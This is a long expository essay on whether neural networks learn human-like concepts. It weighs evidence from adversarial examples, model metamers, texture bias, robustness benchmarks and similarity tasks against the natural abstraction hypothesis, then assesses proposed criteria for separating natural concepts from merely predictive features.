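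In the experiment with television static, participants became more accurate from one trial to the next, which is weak evidence that people can learn to read adversarial images. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so participants may have improved by ruling out images they had already matched. A proper test would train people on one set of images and then show them new ones.

### Images that a network treats as the same

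An adversarial change alters a network's answer while the picture looks much the same to people. In the opposite mismatch, a network represents two pictures in the same way, but they look completely different to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, call the second picture in such a pair a model metamer. The name comes from the study of colour, where metamers are physically different lights that people cannot tell apart.

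They made each metamer as follows:

1. Give the network a natural picture, say of a chair, and record the activity at one of its stages.
2. Start a second picture from random noise.
3. Adjust the second picture's pixels until it produces almost the same activity at that stage.
4. Check that the network also assigns the second picture to the same category.
5. Ask people which of 16 categories the second picture belongs to.

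Recognising a chair means ignoring some differences, such as those in lighting and angle. If a network ignored only the differences that people ignore, every metamer of a chair would still look like a chair to a person.

Metamers for the early stages of the networks closely resembled the original pictures, and people could usually recognise them. For the last stages, many of the metamers looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell almost to chance, about 6% with 16 categories. Feather and colleagues found this pattern in ten standard vision networks, including five trained on larger collections of pictures. Each experiment had about 20 participants. Networks that learned without labels gave similar results, as did networks that recognise spoken words.

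The network may respond to a chair, but its learned category also includes a great deal of noise that no person would call a chair. This is evidence against human-compatibility, and it doesn't rely on an attacker searching for mistakes. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could point out that networks never encounter such noise in training or use, but people haven't encountered it either, and they don't mistake it for chairs.

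Metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50 were also generally unrecognisable to the other models, and across all the models, people and networks tended to recognise the same sets of metamers. The mismatch with people therefore comes largely from quirks of individual networks. This counts against convergence as well as human-compatibility, but it is less damaging to the hypothesis than if all networks shared a category that people lack.

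Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognise, while training with random noise of the same size did not. It also made them easier for other networks to recognise, so Feather and colleagues infer that it removes some of a network's quirks. This agrees with the finding that robust networks have representations more similar to one another. However, people still recognised metamers from the late stages of robust networks less often than natural pictures, even though they had only 16 options to choose from.

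More robust networks did not reliably match human perception better. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how easily people recognised the metamers was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of one network that were about equally robust. One smoothed its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other had a first stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers much more often, which suggests that measuring resistance to small changes is a poor substitute for comparing networks with people directly.

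Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how much larger a network's categories are than human ones. They considered all the images that a network assigns to a category with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from many different noise images and adjusted each one until the network was confident. They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples vary using the participation ratio,

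(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λ are the variances of the samples along independent directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

The ratio was about 10 for CIFAR-10 photographs of a single category, but about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the images that a standard network confidently assigned to that category. For CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, the ratio for larger images was more than 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and it was similar when the text was a string of random letters. Across 18 networks, those with lower ratios were more robust, but even the most robust had ratios far above that of the photographs. The samples began to look right to people only in the few categories with the lowest ratios.

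The main weakness of this comparison is that it uses ordinary photographs to represent everything people would recognise. People can also recognise a cat in a sketch or through static, so the human category is larger than the photographs suggest. This probably doesn't explain the gap, though. If all the variation in the photographs were spread equally over ten directions, adding random noise with the same total variance would raise the ratio only from 10 to about 40.

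The network's ratio is close to the maximum because the samples began as noise, which varies in every direction. This probably means that almost any noise image needs only a modest adjustment before the network confidently classifies it as a cat. The result therefore partly reflects the fact that standard networks are easy to attack, but it also indicates that the category extends through nearly the whole space of possible images. The same is true of a model trained on captions instead of a fixed list of labels.

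### Small changes that do alter human judgement

A robust network's features might be close enough to human ones for attacks on the network to work on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this with 119 people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used versions of ResNet-50 with different amounts of adversarial training to compute alterations to pictures. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of nine kinds of animal.

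The largest alterations in the main comparison had a total size of 30, by the measure Ilyas and colleagues used. Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart on this measure, and people can still recognise a picture after random noise of size 30 is added. But alterations of this size are visible, and if spread evenly over the picture, they would change each pixel value by about 20 of 255 levels.

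Alterations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With alterations from a network trained to resist changes of up to size 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the alterations targeted a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Adding part of a real photograph of the target animal, up to the same limit, had no such effect. The results changed little when people saw the pictures for between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect did not depend on a very brief glimpse.

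Here people did misclassify the pictures according to the original labels, but it is less clear whether they made a mistake. If most people see a dog in an altered picture of a frog, one can argue that the picture now shows a dog. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and noted that researchers who want to fool people with unlimited time will need a better standard of truth than human labels.

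A robust network's features predicted which small changes, out of an enormous number of possible ones, would make a person see a different animal. This is some of the best evidence that robust features are human-compatible. The match is imperfect, however, because people needed changes about twice as large as a second robust network did to reach the same rate of disruption.

The amount of adversarial training mattered too. A network trained against changes of up to 1 matched people less well, and one trained against changes of up to 10 disrupted people's judgements less effectively. Springer and colleagues found a similar pattern in attacks between networks, which transferred best when the source network was only moderately robust.

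The results also show that people are not robust in an absolute sense. If changes to a picture are allowed up to a limit of 30, some of the features that people use to tell animals apart count as non-robust, because an attacker can make them indicate the wrong animal. People and standard networks differ in how large a change it takes to fool them and in what the changed picture looks like. The claim that people don't rely on non-robust features is therefore true only for a limit chosen with human vision in mind.

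### Texture and shape

Some differences between networks and people involve features that people can easily see. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it 22.1% of the time. The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture a poor guide to the category. That network chose the shape about 81% of the time.

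The original figure no longer describes the largest models. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, chose the shape up to 87% of the time. High accuracy alone does not produce this preference for shape. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two networks that were both about 86% accurate on ImageNet, and in a similar test the transformer chose the shape only 46.9% of the time and the other network 41.7%.

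The networks' preference for texture came from particular designs and training data, and it is weak evidence that networks have concepts foreign to humans. People also recognize textures such as elephant skin, but the networks gave them more weight than people do when texture and shape conflicted, which rarely happens in real photographs.

A preference for shape doesn't make the rest of a network human-like either. Feather and colleagues made metamers from networks trained on the repainted pictures, and people found them just as hard to recognise as metamers from ordinary networks. A network can therefore choose shape over texture, as people do, and still treat a picture of a chair the same as an image that looks like noise to people.

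### Accuracy under attack

Progress on adversarial robustness has been much slower. The standard test uses the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that classified 73.71% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with about 71% for the previous best. It classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. Later that year, Sajjad Amini and colleagues reported 75.28% on attacked pictures after adding a step that suppresses small variations in a network's internal activity. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still described neural networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

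To find out whether larger models and more data would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted a formula to the results. With pictures of perfect quality, the formula is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

L is the loss, which combines performance on attacked and unaltered pictures. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fitted value of E corresponds to an accuracy of about 90% under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. The estimate assumes the training methods and network family they tested, so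 a better method could make it obsolete.

Three members of the research team also labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. On average, they got about 64% right, 25 points lower than on the same pictures before the attack. The researchers assumed that people would get all the other pictures right, which gives an overall human accuracy of 90.46%.

Some of the attacked pictures no longer showed the object in their label. Using the answers of the three people and of GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, the researchers judged 727 pictures to be invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like a different object, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others were too ambiguous to identify. Removing the invalid pictures raises both scores:

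| | All attacked pictures | Valid pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The gap between the network and people is therefore about 17 points in either case. The agreement between the human estimate and the predicted limit of 90% is suggestive, but the estimate is based on three people who knew the purpose of the study.

The comparison is also unfair to the network, because the attacker designed every alteration for the network rather than for people. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't show how people would do if someone attacked them directly. Nobody can compute an attack on the human visual system the way they can for a network. Gaziv and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing people and a network on attacks designed for a third system. They found a smaller gap, with people about twice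 as robust as the network.

The invalid pictures are the most interesting for human-compatibility, because successful attacks on a very robust network often produce pictures that people also see as the wrong object. The features such a network still relies on overlap with human ones, as Gaziv and colleagues found with a different set of pictures. But most of the pictures that fooled the network were valid, so its remaining errors can't all come from concepts it shares with people.

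The evidence on scale is mixed. As models have grown, their shape preference has moved most of the way to the human level, but their robust accuracy has risen slowly, even with special training. These trends alone are not enough to determine whether the remaining gap is temporary.

### Similarity judgements

Researchers can also compare concepts using the odd-one-out task, in which a person or a model gets three items and picks the one that fits least well. Given a cat, a green lizard and a leaf, most people would pick the leaf because the other two are animals. A system that relied on colour might pick the cat. From many such choices, researchers can work out how a person or model arranges a set of concepts.

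In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues published *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected about 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 everyday objects from a language model and from a model that also accepts images. They used these choices to derive a 66-dimensional map of the objects. Many of the dimensions had a clear meaning, and the objects clustered into categories much as they do in maps made from people's choices.

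Nobody had trained these models to copy people's odd-one-out choices, but the models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which often describes cats and lizards as animals. The resemblance is therefore good evidence that a learner can recover human concepts from human language, but weaker evidence that a learner without such language would find the same concepts in the world.

Vision models match people less well. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found that these models don't capture every level of the human hierarchy, which runs from fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, to broad ones, such as between living and non-living things. To correct this, they trained a "teacher" model to imitate human similarity judgements, then used it to adjust the representations of other vision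 models already trained on large image collections.

The adjusted models matched human judgements more closely, including a new set at several levels of the hierarchy. This improvement came from training on human judgements, so it doesn't show that the models would have converged on human concepts without that training. However, the adjusted models also did better on a range of other tasks and on unfamiliar kinds of picture. If human categories were arbitrary, imitating them should not have helped with those tasks. This supports the claim that human concepts are useful summaries of the world, but leaves open whether they are the only good ones.

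Odd-one-out tests also can't detect most of the features that threaten human-compatibility, because people choose the objects and choose things they already have words for. A model can group a cat with a lizard rather than a leaf and still identify cats partly by a pattern that nobody notices. For example, in the comparison by Huh and colleagues, CLIP's groupings of pictures matched those of language models more closely than other vision models' groupings did, yet Salvatore and colleagues could turn random noise into images that CLIP scored as better matches for "a photo of a cat" than real photographs of cats.

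## Arguments for separating human concepts from merely predictive features

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can accept that networks use patterns people overlook, as long as they can explain why those patterns are not natural abstractions. To do so, they need a criterion that separates concepts such as "cat" from features that merely predict the label. If the criterion is just whether people notice a feature, the claim that natural abstractions are human-compatible becomes true by definition.

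The same example can test every proposed criterion. An attacker slightly changes the pixels in a photograph of a dog, and an ordinary network then labels it "cat". The relabelling experiments suggest that the change contains a pattern that also occurs in unaltered photographs of cats. A good criterion would exclude this faint pattern and keep the concept "cat", for reasons that don't depend on human eyesight or habits.

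### Stability under small changes

Robustness is the most obvious criterion. A feature counts as a concept only if no small change to the picture can reverse it. The dog's ears and muzzle meet this criterion, but the faint cat pattern doesn't, because the attacker produced it with a change too small for a person to notice.

Ilyas and colleagues hold that people decide which changes are small enough for a classifier to ignore, and that nothing in the data singles out those changes. On this human-centred view, a network that uses the faint cat pattern is doing what it was trained to do, since the pattern predicts the label. Its answer looks like a mistake only to someone who can't see the pattern. They conclude that networks will be both robust and interpretable only if researchers explicitly build human priors into the training.

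This conclusion is a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because features that depend on human priors are human-like partly by design. The features also depend a good deal on the world, since a network could not find ears in photographs that contained none, whatever the limit on pixel changes.

Whether a feature counts as robust also depends on whose vision is used to limit an attacker's changes to an image. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner gives the example of birds that have an extra type of colour receptor. Plumage that looks uniformly dull to a person may have sharp contrasts for such a bird. An attacker could erase those contrasts under a limit based on human vision, but not under one based on the bird's. A feature that responds to the plumage could therefore be non-robust by the human standard and robust by the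 bird's.

A defender could instead keep the features that survive poor light, dust and sensor noise, but this is a different criterion from surviving the worst small change, because natural noise is mostly random and an attack is not. In the earlier example of 10,000 weak coordinates, an attacker who shifts each coordinate by 0.1 reverses the sign of their average on practically every input. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate raises the standard deviation of the average only from 0.01 to 0.01005, so the sign is still wrong only about three times in ten million. Real fragile patterns may survive ordinary damage less well than this example does, as the tests on damaged medical images suggest.

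Judging features by their robustness also fails for the X-ray stamp, which is robust but irrelevant to the diagnosis, and for the faint crack, which is fragile but is what the inspector wants to find.

### Immaturity

Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, has sketched how interpretability changes as models get stronger. Simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are harder because they lack the capacity to fully express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused ones. Models become easier to interpret again as their concepts approach the human level, then harder as they move on to concepts that people don't have. The dip in interpretability between simple models and human-level ones is called the valley of confused abstractions.

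In 2021, a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis placed non-robust features in this valley, arguing that a network responds to the faint cat pattern because its concept of a cat is only half formed. The defender attributed this mostly to narrow data. Image classifiers learn from separate still pictures, while human vision evolved in a moving, three-dimensional world. An early human who studied the fur of a leaping tiger, instead of reacting to a large orange shape, would probably not have survived. Training only on still pictures puts much less pressure on a network to separate an object's shape from its surface.

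The immaturity reply has two versions, which lead to different predictions. If the problem is a lack of capacity, larger networks should rely less on fragile patterns. They should also have fewer units that respond to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, because they have room to represent each separately. If the problem is narrow data, more still photographs won't help much, but video should. One reader proposed testing the second version by checking whether models that generate video or reconstruct three-dimensional scenes are much less biased toward texture than image classifiers are.

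The evidence on the first version is mixed, since the largest models have come close to the human preference for shape but remain much easier to fool than people. Whether any result could refute the immaturity reply depends on how one measures a model's strength. If strength means accuracy on ordinary photographs, there is already evidence against the reply, because networks have done extremely well on standard image-recognition tests without losing their fragile features. A defender can answer that strength means general competence, but no one has specified what level of competence corresponds to each point on Olah's curve, so the curve can fit almost any result. A defender could explain fragile features in a strong model by saying it is still in the curve's valley, and strange features in an even stronger model by saying it has passed the human level.

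A defender can make this reply testable by stating in advance what level of general ability and what kind of training data should stop the faint cat pattern from affecting the label. If the explanation is that learners arrive at human concepts only when their data resemble human experience, then convergence holds for a narrower range of systems than Wentworth proposed.

Even if models become more human-like, they may not stay that way. One reader suggested that human concepts are the best approximations available at a human level of knowledge, and that more capable learners would replace them, much as physicists replaced classical mechanics with quantum mechanics when they studied atoms. Human-compatibility would then hold for models of roughly human ability and fail for stronger ones. The 2021 defender also thought human concepts were unlikely to remain the best ones at every level, especially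 in tasks where people have little experience.

### Relevance far away

Wentworth's own criterion is that an abstraction summarises whatever information about one part of the world is relevant far away. The faint cat pattern in the altered photograph is irrelevant to anything outside the picture, including whether the dog will bark or chase cats.

But the criterion has to apply to the pattern across all photographs, and in ordinary ones the pattern is a sign of a cat. Suppose a collection of animals is half cats and half dogs, and the pattern appears in 95% of the cat photographs and 5% of the dog photographs. At feeding time, a cat meows with probability 0.9 and a dog never does. The chance that a randomly chosen animal will meow is then 0.45. If its photograph contains the pattern, the chance rises to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The pattern is therefore relevant far away, just as a fragile pattern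 could share information with much of the picture in the earlier redundancy calculation.

A defender can improve the criterion by asking what the pattern adds once the species is known. If the animal is a cat, the chance of meowing is 0.9 with or without the pattern. Statisticians say the species "screens off" the pattern from the meowing. The mediation condition for natural latents rests on the same idea. Screening off is a reason to prefer "cat" to the faint cat pattern, and it doesn't depend on human vision.

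However, the species also screens off the ears. Someone who knows the animal is a cat learns nothing more about its meowing from the shape of its ears in the photograph. The ears and the faint cat pattern are both clues to the species, so the criterion distinguishes them from the concept but doesn't distinguish clues that people use from clues that only networks use.

Some clues may also be worth tracking even when the category is already known. For example, the texture of a cat's coat might help predict how much fur the cat will leave on the sofa. The faint cat pattern could pass the test for the same reason if it comes from the coat, but it should fail if it comes from the camera's sensor.

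A defender can still claim that two learners have converged if both track "cat", even when one relies on ears and the other on fur. The learners would then share the concept but not the way they recognise it, so they will still disagree about the altered dog. It is also unclear whether an image classifier tracks "cat" in Wentworth's sense, because its training rewards it for producing the right label and does not require it to learn what else is true of cats.

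### Usefulness across learning objectives

Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should be useful to learners with different training objectives, a criterion that fits the phrase "a wide variety of cognitive systems" more directly. The features they took from supervised networks were much less useful to contrastive and diffusion learners, so the faint cat pattern mostly fails this test if it resembles those features.

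The criterion has the advantage of not mentioning people, but its results depend on which objectives are listed. Li and colleagues score a feature by its usefulness to the learner that benefits least, so adding an objective can lower the score but never raise it, and almost any feature would fail if the list were long enough. For example, "this bird is red" would probably score badly if the list included a contrastive learner trained to ignore recolouring, although people notice red easily and it may matter a great deal to other birds.

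Taking the average score instead would avoid this problem, but the result would depend on which learners were included. The faint cat pattern would score well across four kinds of supervised classifier and one contrastive learner, but poorly across four kinds of contrastive learner and one supervised classifier. Researchers therefore need an independent reason to include an objective, such as evidence that it resembles something many learners have to do.

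A feature could also pass the test, by being useful across objectives, without being a human concept. For example, a regular texture from a camera sensor might help one learner predict labels, another fill in missing patches and a third remove noise.

### Learning from a few examples

As a quick first check for whether something is probably a natural abstraction, Wentworth asks whether people can usually work out what he means from a few examples, without a formal definition. "Tree" passes easily. The check relies on examples because definitions of everyday words nearly always have loopholes, even when the concept is clear. Similarly, no finite box is certain to contain every point drawn from a normal distribution, but the mean and covariance describe the whole distribution.

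The faint cat pattern appears to be too complex to learn from a handful of examples. A yes-or-no example provides at most one bit of information. Choosing among 30,000 possible meanings for a new word takes about 15 bits, so 15 well-chosen examples could be enough. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and even a pattern that only specifies whether each value should be slightly higher or lower takes 3,072 bits to describe. A learner that considers all such patterns equally likely would need at least 3,072 yes-or-no examples to identify one exactly. Networks can learn such patterns because they train on tens of thousands of pictures.

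This check gives a defender a reason, unrelated to eyesight, to exclude the faint cat pattern. But it assumes that the learner starts with a short list of likely concepts that includes "cat" but not the pattern. A learner with a different list might pick up the pattern from a few examples and struggle with "cat". The check is evidence of naturalness if the structure of the world determines the list, but if the list comes from the human brain or from culture, the check only identifies concepts that suit people.

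The pattern still has to be magnified before the check, to rule out eyesight as the obstacle. That seems feasible, since Engstrom and colleagues credit commentators on the 2019 experiments with visualising useful non-robust features. If people could learn the magnified pattern from a few examples, it would count as a concept that people could have but don't.

The check is too strict for some concepts, such as those of quantum mechanics, which describe the world very well but are hard to learn because everyday life provides no examples. It may be too lenient for others, such as values. People who share a culture can often infer one another's values from a few examples, but this is harder across cultures, so their success may depend on what they already have in common. The check is therefore useful for little more than a first pass, which is how Wentworth uses it.

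### Artefacts and the riddle of induction

Philosophers have long asked where the short list of concepts comes from. Nelson Goodman posed the question with an invented word, "grue", which applies to things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports both the prediction that emeralds examined after t will be green and the prediction that they will be blue, but people make only the first. Goodman called predicates that support such predictions "projectible" and asked why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

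The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would also need a time to define "green", as grue before t and bleen afterwards. They would think "green" was the artificial word. Goodman concluded that "green" has the advantage only because people have long used it successfully, which may be a historical accident. W. V. Quine replied that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that helped their ancestors survive. This is some reason to trust human categories, but it doesn't show that other categories would fail.

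The natural abstraction hypothesis offers a third answer, in which the world makes the same predicates projectible for every learner. Buckner points out that non-robust features are a difficult case because they help classify new photographs, and so seem projectible, but are not natural in Quine's sense. Quine expected mature sciences to replace intuitive similarity with whatever worked best, so a follower of Quine could welcome features that people can't see if they led to better science.

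The faint cat pattern resembles "grue" in one respect. "Is a cat" and "has the pattern" agree on most ordinary photographs, much as "green" and "grue" agree on every emerald before t. They disagree when an attacker alters a picture. Training data without such pictures do little to favor a classifier that uses one over a classifier that uses the other.

Buckner thinks a fragile pattern may be an artefact, which arises from the interaction between the world and the way an instrument processes it, and that researchers have been too quick to assume such a pattern must be either noise or a real property of the object. A lens flare shows where the light source is and how bright it is, but its shape depends on the lens. When Buckner lived in Germany, one forest on a cycling route reliably set off a migraine aura, probably because sunlight flickered through the trees. The aura occurred nowhere else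 during that time, so it was a perfect sign that Buckner was in the forest, even though it was not a property of the forest.

Neural networks produce artefacts too. Early image generators left checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these to an interaction between a design setting and the data, and learned to reduce them. The faint cat pattern might have a similar origin. Cat fur could have statistical properties that one kind of network, but not another, turns into a strong internal signal. The pattern would then carry real information about cats, but stand out only because of how the network works. This would also explain why attacks transfer well among supervised networks but poorly between learning paradigms.

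To identify artefacts, Buckner recommends sorting fragile features into types and finding out which design choices produce each type. Goh's work provides a start. A blend of a robust feature and junk is dispensable, because the robust feature predicts better on its own. A sum of many weak patterns may be worth keeping, like a texture that people can't see. (Buckner describes these sums as robust, but the one Goh built was fragile.)

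Sociologists ask people the same question in several ways and trust the answers that recur. Researchers can also use this method, called triangulation, by training very different networks on the same data and seeing which features recur. But it is hard to know what to vary, because if five architectures share the setting that causes an artefact, all five will reproduce it and it will look real.

The third test is intervention. Migraine medicine would change the aura but not the forest, which shows that the aura is not a property of the forest. Editing a photograph can't serve as this test, because erasing either the faint cat pattern or the ears leaves the cat unchanged. A better experiment would change the animal and the equipment separately. A researcher could photograph a cat before and after clipping its fur, then photograph it with another camera and run the pictures through several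 kinds of network. The pattern would be a property of the cat if it disappeared with the fur, and an artefact if it appeared with only one camera or one kind of network.

This is a better way to classify fragile patterns than human visibility, because it depends on where they come from. But it doesn't always give one answer. Lens flares are usually defects, but the director J.J. Abrams wanted them in his *Star Trek* film. Similarly, when engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum shows accurately where the jump is but overshoots the signal's height next to it. Whether the overshoot is useful depends on what the engineer wants to know. Likewise, the faint cat pattern might be good enough for sorting holiday photographs but dangerous in a security system.

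A predictive feature that isn't an artefact may still not match any human concept. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Buckner speculates that such networks rely on "interaction fingerprints" spread across the whole protein, which may resemble non-robust features in images. If biologists could manipulate a fingerprint to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint was real, even if no one could grasp it intuitively. Proponents of the natural abstraction hypothesis would then have to count it as a natural abstraction that people lack, or explain why it was not one.

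### The objection from the observer's aims and senses

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the search for a criterion altogether. Its author argues that when two systems share a concept, the cause is almost entirely the similarity between the systems. Convergence would require at least four things to match:

- Senses: a system with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", while an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera will not.
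- Surroundings: an inhabitant of North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid outsiders, has probably never formed the concept of a laptop.
- Constraints such as memory: a tarantula could attend lectures on Bulgarian history without forming the concept of Bulgaria.
- Goals: honeybees have a use for distinguishing the dance that signals flowers 40 metres away, but most people don't.

If all four have to match, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems learn identical concepts.

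The post isolates the effect of goals with a game on a board of 36 squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor around the board and can flip the colour of the square under it. Player A wants the top half black and the bottom half white. Player B wants the inner 4-by-4 square black and the rim white. Without concepts, a player needs a separate rule for each square and colour, which makes 72 rules. Each player needs only four rules with the right concepts, which are "top half" and "bottom half" for A and "inner square" and "rim" for B.

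The two players' concepts are unrelated. In both the top and bottom halves, eight of the 18 squares belong to the inner square, so knowing which half a square is in provides no information about whether it is on the rim. An image classifier may be in a similar position to player A. The faint cat pattern helps it reach its goal, but people with other goals have no use for the pattern.

In the comments on the post, Wentworth accepted only that learners need mostly the same environment. He said their senses can differ, but the more they differ, the more capable the learners must be to converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He also denied that constraints and goals have to match. Finding that systems with different goals failed to converge would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis, provided their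 goals required fairly general abilities and the systems acquired them. A narrower system would usually learn a subset of the same discrete set of concepts.

Wentworth expects nearly all highly capable systems to use natural abstractions in practice. A very capable system could manage without them, for instance by simulating every particle, but it would need exponentially more computing power or training data.

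The board game is weaker evidence against this position than it first appears. Its squares start with random colours, so no part of the board can be used to predict another. On Wentworth's theory, such a board has no interesting natural abstractions. Another reader correctly pointed out that if A and B played on the same board, A would need B's concepts to predict B's moves, and vice versa. But each player's goals would then be part of the other's environment. By the same reasoning, someone who works with an image classifier has a reason to learn about the faint cat pattern, because it helps predict the classifier's mistakes. The game does show that a concept can be useful to a learner without being natural.

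A reader also cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but learned to speak using her other senses. Her case shows that a person can acquire familiar concepts without relying on sight or hearing. It is weaker evidence that she would have formed them on her own, because her teachers already had the concepts and worked hard to teach them to her.

Wentworth's earlier working answer covered systems that had many parts and were shaped by a step-by-step process, which includes image classifiers. If the hypothesis instead requires only highly capable general systems to converge, classifiers' fragile features no longer count against it, but the similarities between classifiers are also weaker evidence for it. His prediction that narrow systems use concepts from the natural set remains relevant, though. If the faint cat pattern belongs to that set, capable people with the right instruments should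 eventually find it useful, as they did infrared light. If it doesn't, the prediction fails for classifiers.

A critic with a background in physics extended the objection in 2026, using Wentworth's favourite example, a gas. To define a gas's entropy, physicists divide its possible states into cells and count the cells, but the laws of motion don't determine how large the cells should be. A gas of molecules and a gas of light both have a temperature, but they share no single microscopic property that corresponds to it. The critic sees physics as a patchwork of theories that work at different scales, connected by choices an observer has to make. On this view, a model trained only on quantum simulations might develop concepts with no counterpart in the everyday world.

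Wentworth argues that the explanation should start with the gas. After a short time, any observer, whether a human, an alien or a superintelligence, can use only a few stable quantities, such as the gas's energy, to predict its motion. The problem with entropy barely weakens this claim, because the energy of an isolated gas is constant however anyone divides up its states.

The claim depends on how precisely the observer can measure. Someone who could measure every molecule exactly would not need a summary. But if each collision made a measurement error ten times larger, predicting 20 collisions ahead would take 20 extra decimal places, and molecules in ordinary air collide billions of times a second. Any realistic observer loses the details almost immediately, so this dependence hardly matters.

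In a gas, the details disappear before they reach any realistic observer, but the image file preserves the faint cat pattern, and the network receives every pixel value. A person looking at the same picture largely misses the pattern because of the limits of human vision. The objection about senses is therefore much stronger for non-robust features than for temperature, and Wentworth's answer about gases doesn't remove it.

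### Which claims the replies protect

The replies protect different parts of the natural abstraction hypothesis, and some protect a part only by building it into the criterion.

| Reply | Does it exclude the faint cat pattern? | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Stability under small changes | Yes, with a limit based on human vision | Human-compatibility, partly by construction |
| Immaturity | Only in models that are strong enough or have richer data | Both convergence and human-compatibility, if the prediction is right |
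| Relevance far away | It ranks "cat" above the pattern but treats the pattern like other clues | Convergence on "cat", but not on how to recognise one |
| Usefulness across objectives | Mostly | Convergence, partly by construction |
| Learning from a few examples | Apparently, at least without magnification | Human-compatibility, by construction |
| Artefacts | Only if the pattern comes from the camera or the network | Convergence on features that belong to the world |
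| General ability | Only if highly capable learners have no use for it | Convergence among such learners |

Other defences fall back on Maxwell's useful abstraction hypothesis, as the 2021 defender did when discussing differences between cultures. Under that hypothesis, the faint cat pattern could be another useful concept alongside the human ones. These defences therefore don't support convergence on a single set of concepts or guarantee that the set is human.

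Human-compatibility is probably also too broad a test of whether a concept is natural, because some human concepts may not be. The concept of a tree seems to depend mostly on trees, but the concept of justice may depend heavily on social instincts that evolution could have shaped differently.

The most convincing defence of the distinction would select features by a criterion that doesn't refer to people, then show that people can learn those features. The criterion could be usefulness across objectives and the test could be learnability from a few examples, because neither property implies the other by definition.
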